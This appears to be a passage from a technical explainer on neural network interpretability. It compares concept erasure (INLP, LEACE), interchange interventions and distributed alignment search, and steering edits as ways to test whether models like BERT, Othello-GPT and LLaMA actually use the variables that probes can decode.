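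Neither method removes everything. In code C, the average activation is the same for both values of *a*, so LEACE changes nothing, but a linear probe can still read *a* perfectly among the inputs with *b* = 1. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore contrasts erasure over a whole dataset with erasure within each class of the task the activations are used for.

If erasing a variable makes the network's output worse, and removing the same number of random directions does not, the output depended on something that the erasure removed.

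### Interchange

An interchange takes the variable's value from another run. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, replaces the variable's part of the base activations with the corresponding part from the source, and lets the base run continue. If a rotation R lines the variable up with certain coordinates, the new vector is

h′ = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source),

where P₁ keeps the variable's coordinates and P₀ keeps the rest. A hypothesis about the network's algorithm predicts the output after each swap. The share of swaps with the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

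*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the rotation by gradient descent while the network's weights stay frozen. The paper illustrates DAS with a network that receives two bits, p and q, and should output "true" only if both are 1. The network's two hidden neurons hold the pair (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the sum of the two neurons' values exceeds 1.8.

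A base input with p = 0 and q = 1 gives (−0.34, 0.94), and a source input with both bits at 1 gives (0.60, 1.28). Swapping in the source's p should make the output true. Copying the first neuron's value from the source gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to only 1.54, so the output is false. If we first rotate both vectors back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and rotating that forward gives a sum of 1.88, so the output is true.

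When swaps between many pairs of inputs produce the predicted outputs, the subspace has the variable's role in the algorithm. This is a stronger result than the other two interventions can give, because the prediction covers each value of the variable and how it combines with the rest of the base input.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared how readable a property is with how much a network depends on it by erasing the property. They used INLP to remove six grammatical properties from BERT's final layer and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. The words were visible in the input, so BERT was right 94% of the time before the removals. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

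| Property | Probe | Commonest class | Directions removed | Words after erasure | Words after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
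| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe could tell where phrases began and ended with over 80% accuracy. Erasing this information did not hurt the network's performance when the words were visible, and lowered it by at most 1.5 points when they were hidden, as in BERT's training. Across the six properties tested, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property hurt performance, although six is too few to measure a correlation well.

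The kinds of mistake BERT made after losing coarse part-of-speech information are more informative than the overall drop in accuracy. When the words were hidden, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT often put a noun or a verb where a small grammatical word belonged. Removing random directions instead left accuracy on determiners unchanged, so general damage doesn't explain the pattern.

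The first row is much weaker evidence. INLP removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activation vectors, which would badly damage almost any network. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. After INLP erased dependency labels, BERT predicted 8.7% of the words correctly, but it predicted only 4.7% correctly after the removal of as many random directions, so the result gave no evidence that BERT used the labels. LEACE removed just 41 directions, and BERT then predicted 86.8% correctly, compared with 93.7% after random removal. With LEACE, the estimated drop in accuracy from erasing dependency labels was therefore about 7 points instead of about 85, and it was larger than the drop from random removal.

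A property's readability still did not show how much the network used it. With LEACE, coarse parts of speech were the most readable of the three properties (92%), but removing them lowered performance the least (4 points). Removing fine parts of speech, which were slightly less readable (89%), lowered it by 23 points.

A small effect can also be misleading, because later layers may restore what an edit removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 points. Those layers presumably recovered the property from traces that a linear probe cannot read. *LEACE* addresses this by erasing the property again at every layer. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised it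 to 3.24 bits, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the erasure method.

### Editing the Othello board

The model in the Othello experiments learned from games whose players chose randomly among legal moves, so it has no strategy and its predictions indicate which moves it treats as legal. This makes it easy to check the effect of changing the activations so that a probe decodes a different owner for one disc. A researcher compares the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

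*Emergent World Representations* describes such edits made with nonlinear probes. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, shows that pushing the activations along the directions for "mine" and "yours" was enough. In both papers, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, although the list of moves in the input had not changed.

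These edits provide evidence for the relabelling that accuracy alone cannot. Pushing towards "mine" makes a disc black when Black is to move and white when White is to move, so the model evidently uses ownership relative to the player. The edits also suggest that the model stores the squares separately. Whether a move is legal depends on the discs along whole lines of the board, so the model's predictions would be unlikely to fit the altered board if changing one square had scrambled the others.

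### Good readers that are poor levers

In the two-neuron example, the best direction for reading differed from the best direction for writing because the noise was correlated. This difference seems to be common in language models. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares a continuous range of directions while holding the side effects of steering fixed. It finds that the most accurate direction for reading a concept is not the most effective one for steering the model towards it. The most effective steering direction depends on the concept, the layer and the texts.

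*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) reports a sharper split between detecting a concept and writing its name, in a model that reasons about mathematics. Vectors that detect what a text is about do not make the model write the concept's name. Other vectors do, but they detect concepts poorly. On 856 first mentions of a concept in the model's reasoning, looking 64 tokens ahead, they distinguished an approaching mention from earlier parts of the same text with an AUROC of only 0.59. Removing them still reduced how often the model wrote the word by 33% to 41%.

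A probe's direction can also mix parts that matter for the network's output with parts that don't. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to split the truth probe of Bürger and colleagues into features in the language model Gemma-2-9B. Removing features important for both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing equally large sets of features important only for the probe mostly changed the probe's reading and flipped 6% of outputs, while removing random features flipped 1%.

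A network may still use a variable even if removing the probe's direction has no effect, because the removal can leave most of the variable in place, as it did in the two-neuron layer. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a probe for false premises in the model Minerva-7B that was at best 77% accurate. Removing what the probe had found changed the output in only three cases, no more than a control did. The paper infers that the probe captures a genuine representation that the model does not use when it produces the falsehood, but the model may have been using what was left after the removal.

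The gap between reading a relation and controlling the output through it also varies from model to model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studies relations such as the one between a category and its members. In two Llama models, linear directions worked fairly well both for reading the relation and for changing the model's output. In Qwen3 14B, reading scores were often reasonable, but the same kind of direction had only weak control over the output.

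### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can produce activations that no input would. Because the network never learned to handle them, its response may reveal little about ordinary runs. Suppose a neuron in the next layer outputs ReLU(h₁ − 20), where h₁ is the first neuron's output in the example. It outputs zero on practically every real input, but steering with α = 30 would make its output positive. The researcher might then attribute to the steering direction an effect that it practically never has on real inputs.

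Interchange can produce an abnormal combination of numbers, although it seems safer because both sets come from real runs. If a is 1 in both runs and n is 1 in the source and −1 in the base, copying the first neuron gives (4, −1). Each entry is ordinary, but the probe (1, −3) now outputs 7, whereas on real inputs it outputs only 1 or −1. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem. In its account of DAS, a separate subspace holds activity irrelevant to the behaviour under study. An edit that disturbs such activity may look harmless on one task and cause problems on another.

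The erasure results may include some of this damage. Erasing part-of-speech information from every layer of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model raised its loss to 3.20 bits per byte. A predictor that uses only how common each token is has a loss of 2.66. Losing grammatical information alone should not make a model worse than that.

Keeping edits within the range of values seen on real inputs helps, as does comparing them with random edits of the same size. That comparison is imperfect, because a random direction in a large space usually has little to do with anything the network computes.

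### Alignments that fit any algorithm

DAS learns its rotation from the results of interventions, so it may find a way to control the network that the network never uses. Replacing the rotation with a more flexible map increases this risk. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task.

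The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activation vectors, that for every required output, each layer has some activation vector that produces it, and that the algorithm's steps can be matched in order to the network's layers. An unrestricted map can then do the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network. It can work out the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables, and, after a swap, choose an activation vector that makes the network output the right answer.

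This also happened in practice. In one task, a language model reads that two people did something together and that one then gave something to somebody, and it has to name the other person. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% interchange accuracy on versions of Pythia with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

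The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, and a map that fits every known input may fail on new ones. This only partly answers the objection, because the experiments measured accuracy on held-out swaps. A better answer is to restrict the map's complexity and compare networks. An eight-layer nonlinear map worked throughout training, but maps with one or two layers worked only later in training. How simple a map can be and still work is therefore informative, much as a short description length is for probes, and an untrained copy of the network serves as the control.

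The usual restriction is to keep the map linear. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pre-trained large language model that used a variable with a nonlinear code, so this restriction may exclude little that models use. However, researchers who search mainly with linear maps would seldom find such a variable. Linear maps can also still mislead. Geiger and colleagues could raise interchange accuracy in a random network by making its hidden layer far larger than its 16-number input. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps connect unrelated features to imitate the variable in the hypothesis. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject came to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are less prone to this, but they failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

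### Changing one variable and leaving the others alone

Successful control does not by itself show that the network stores a variable separately. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a BERT model that judged whether one sentence implied another when the two differed in a single word. They found a subspace that behaved like a variable for the relation between the words, such as that "dog" implies "mammal", with an interchange accuracy of 100%. But a second rotation split this subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity. Swapping the subspace's values between inputs had worked because the two words determine the relation, so the network did not need to store the relation itself at that point.

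Another of their networks judged whether two pairs of objects were both equal or both unequal, as opposed to one of each. DAS again found subspaces for whether each pair was equal, with an accuracy of up to 100%, compared with 60% for a search over groups of neurons. This time, the attempt to find an object's identity inside the equality subspace scored 51%, about chance, which is better evidence that the network represents equality as a separate variable.

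The most useful check is whether an edit leaves other variables unchanged. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) presents this as a benefit of DAS, which assumes that each variable has its own subspace and can be changed without affecting other information. The small codes show how to test that assumption. In code A, (a, b), copying the first neuron from the source changes only a, whatever the source's b is. In code B, (a, b, ab), the third entry should become the source's a times the base's b. An interchange only adds part of one vector to part of the other, so it cannot produce that product under any rotation. If the researcher copies the first and third neurons, the result is correct when b is the same in both runs and wrong when it differs.

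The source and the base should therefore also differ in the other variables, and the same edit should work for every combination of their values. The researcher also has to measure outputs that depend on those variables. In code B, a failed swap goes undetected if nothing later in the network uses the third neuron. In the layer (a + 3n, n), swapping along the probe's direction always transfers a correctly, but it also shifts n by up to 0.6, which shows only in outputs that depend on n. No rotation makes it possible to swap a there without changing n, because a and n move the activations in directions that are not perpendicular. A general linear map could, but with a greater risk of parasite features.

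Some edits come close to this standard. When Csordás and colleagues replaced one token in the memory of their small recurrent networks, the networks usually reproduced the whole altered sequence, including the tokens that were meant to stay the same. A probe could not have provided this evidence because it doesn't change the network's activations. But interventions can provide it only for variables that affect the output. For a variable that the network stores but never uses, researchers have to rely on the geometry of the activations and on transfer across conditions.
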